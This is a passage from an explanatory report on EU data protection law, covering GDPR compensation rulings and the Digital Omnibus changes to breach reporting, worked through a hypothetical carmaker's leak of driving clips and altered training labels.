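Fines go to the state, but Article 82 gives people a separate right to compensation for material damage, such as stolen money, and non-material damage, such as distress. In May 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a claimant must show an infringement, damage and a causal link between them, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness (Case C-300/21).

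Few people in the leaked clips could prove a financial loss, so most claims would depend on fear of misuse. In the Bulgarian tax case, one of the people affected claimed about €510 in compensation for the fear that someone would misuse the published data. The Court accepted that such fear can itself be non-material damage, even without any actual misuse, if the national court finds the fear well founded.

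In a later case, staff at a German electronics shop handed one customer's purchase and credit documents to another customer and got them back within about half an hour. The Court ruled in January 2024 that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not justify compensation if the other person never learned what the documents contained (Case C-687/21). Owners would therefore have a much stronger case if the manufacturer's access logs showed that an outsider had downloaded their clips than if the clips had merely been accessible.

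Germany's Federal Court of Justice made claims easier in November 2024 (case VI ZR 10/24). Strangers had misused a Facebook search feature to match phone numbers with profiles, and data on about 533 million users appeared online in 2021. The court ruled that losing control of one's data is itself damage, so claimants need not prove misuse or particular fears. It indicated that about €100 could be reasonable for loss of control alone. At that rate, paying every customer in the example would cost

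100,000 × €100 = €10 million

If the 200,000 passers-by also received €100 each, the total would be €30 million, but they would first have to find out that they appeared in the clips. Even customers might not bother to sue over €100. If only 5% of them claimed, the cost would be €500,000. Collective actions could raise that number. The German consumer federation vzbv filed one against Meta over the Facebook leak in December 2024.

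The €100 figure can vary between cases, because the German court told judges to consider how sensitive the data are, how many people could have received them, for how long, and whether the person can regain control. The last factor supports a higher award for driving video, since someone can replace a leaked phone number but would have to move house if a clip showed their front door. In January 2025, under a separate data protection law for EU institutions, the EU's General Court awarded a German man €400 because the European Commission had caused his IP address to reach Meta in the United States.

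Later rulings leave some doubt about whether loss of control is always enough. In January 2025 the German court rejected a claim over a single unwanted advertising email because the recipient had shown neither a loss of control nor a well-founded fear. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a job applicant after a bank employee accidentally revealed the applicant's salary negotiations to someone else (Case C-655/23). It held that worry or annoyance can qualify as damage, but that claimants must show they have these feelings and suffer negative consequences. A customer who was not bothered by the leak might therefore win €100 under the German court's approach but nothing in another country.

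The manufacturer can avoid paying only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The Court ruled in April 2024 (Case C-741/21) that it cannot simply blame an employee who ignored instructions. If a labelling firm shares responsibility for the leak, the victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the two then divide the cost.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

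The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would require companies to notify the authority only if a breach is likely to create a high risk. It would also extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours, as Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* explains. The manufacturer in the example would then have until Friday at 09:00. Its duty to inform customers without undue delay would stay the same.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported both of these changes, although they opposed the proposed change to the definition of personal data. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026), they expected the changes to reduce paperwork considerably without weakening people's protection. An extra day would help a company identify which clips an intruder had taken, but other deadlines would remain. For example, carmakers covered by the NIS 2 directive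 must send the cybersecurity authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

The Commission also wanted a single European portal for incident reports, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Slides published by the Council of the EU list five laws whose reports would go through it, including the GDPR and NIS 2. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, companies would keep reporting directly to the authorities until the portal was ready. The portal was planned for 18 months after the law takes effect, or 24 months if testing revealed problems.

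Several member states objected that the portal would be complex and could endanger national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. A central record of unrepaired weaknesses across Europe would be valuable to an attacker. In a joint paper cited in comments published by the Council of the EU, the Netherlands, Italy, Germany, Spain, Sweden and France argued that a portal would not fix the underlying problem of differing reporting rules. They preferred to harmonise the rules and provide an information point.

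The position the member states agreed in October 2026 largely follows this approach. It provides for an entry point in each country and an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A carmaker could report a leak and the related cyberattack through the same national entry point, but an attack that affected several countries might still involve several entry points. White reports that the position includes provisions on cross-border notifications.

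The Council changed its position on the deadline during the negotiations. A draft that its presidency circulated in May 2026 appears to have restored the 72-hour limit. A 179-page text, described in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), replaced that draft in October. The new text sets the limit at 96 hours, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), and keeps the higher threshold for reporting.

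For poisoning, that threshold would matter more than the extra day. The manufacturer would still have to report the leak of 100,000 clips, because it creates a high risk. It might not have to report a deleted box on an identifiable child if authorities consider only the harm to the child in the clip. Current law requires it to report such a breach unless the breach is unlikely to create a risk, but under the new rule it could record the incident internally without notifying any authority.

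The May draft would have the EDPB publish lists of circumstances in which a breach is, or is not, likely to create a high risk, and review them at least every three years. It would also have the EDPB issue guidelines on appropriate security under Article 32. If these provisions remain in the final text, the EDPB could use them to clarify whether a manufacturer must report altered training data when the alteration endangers people who do not appear in the recordings.
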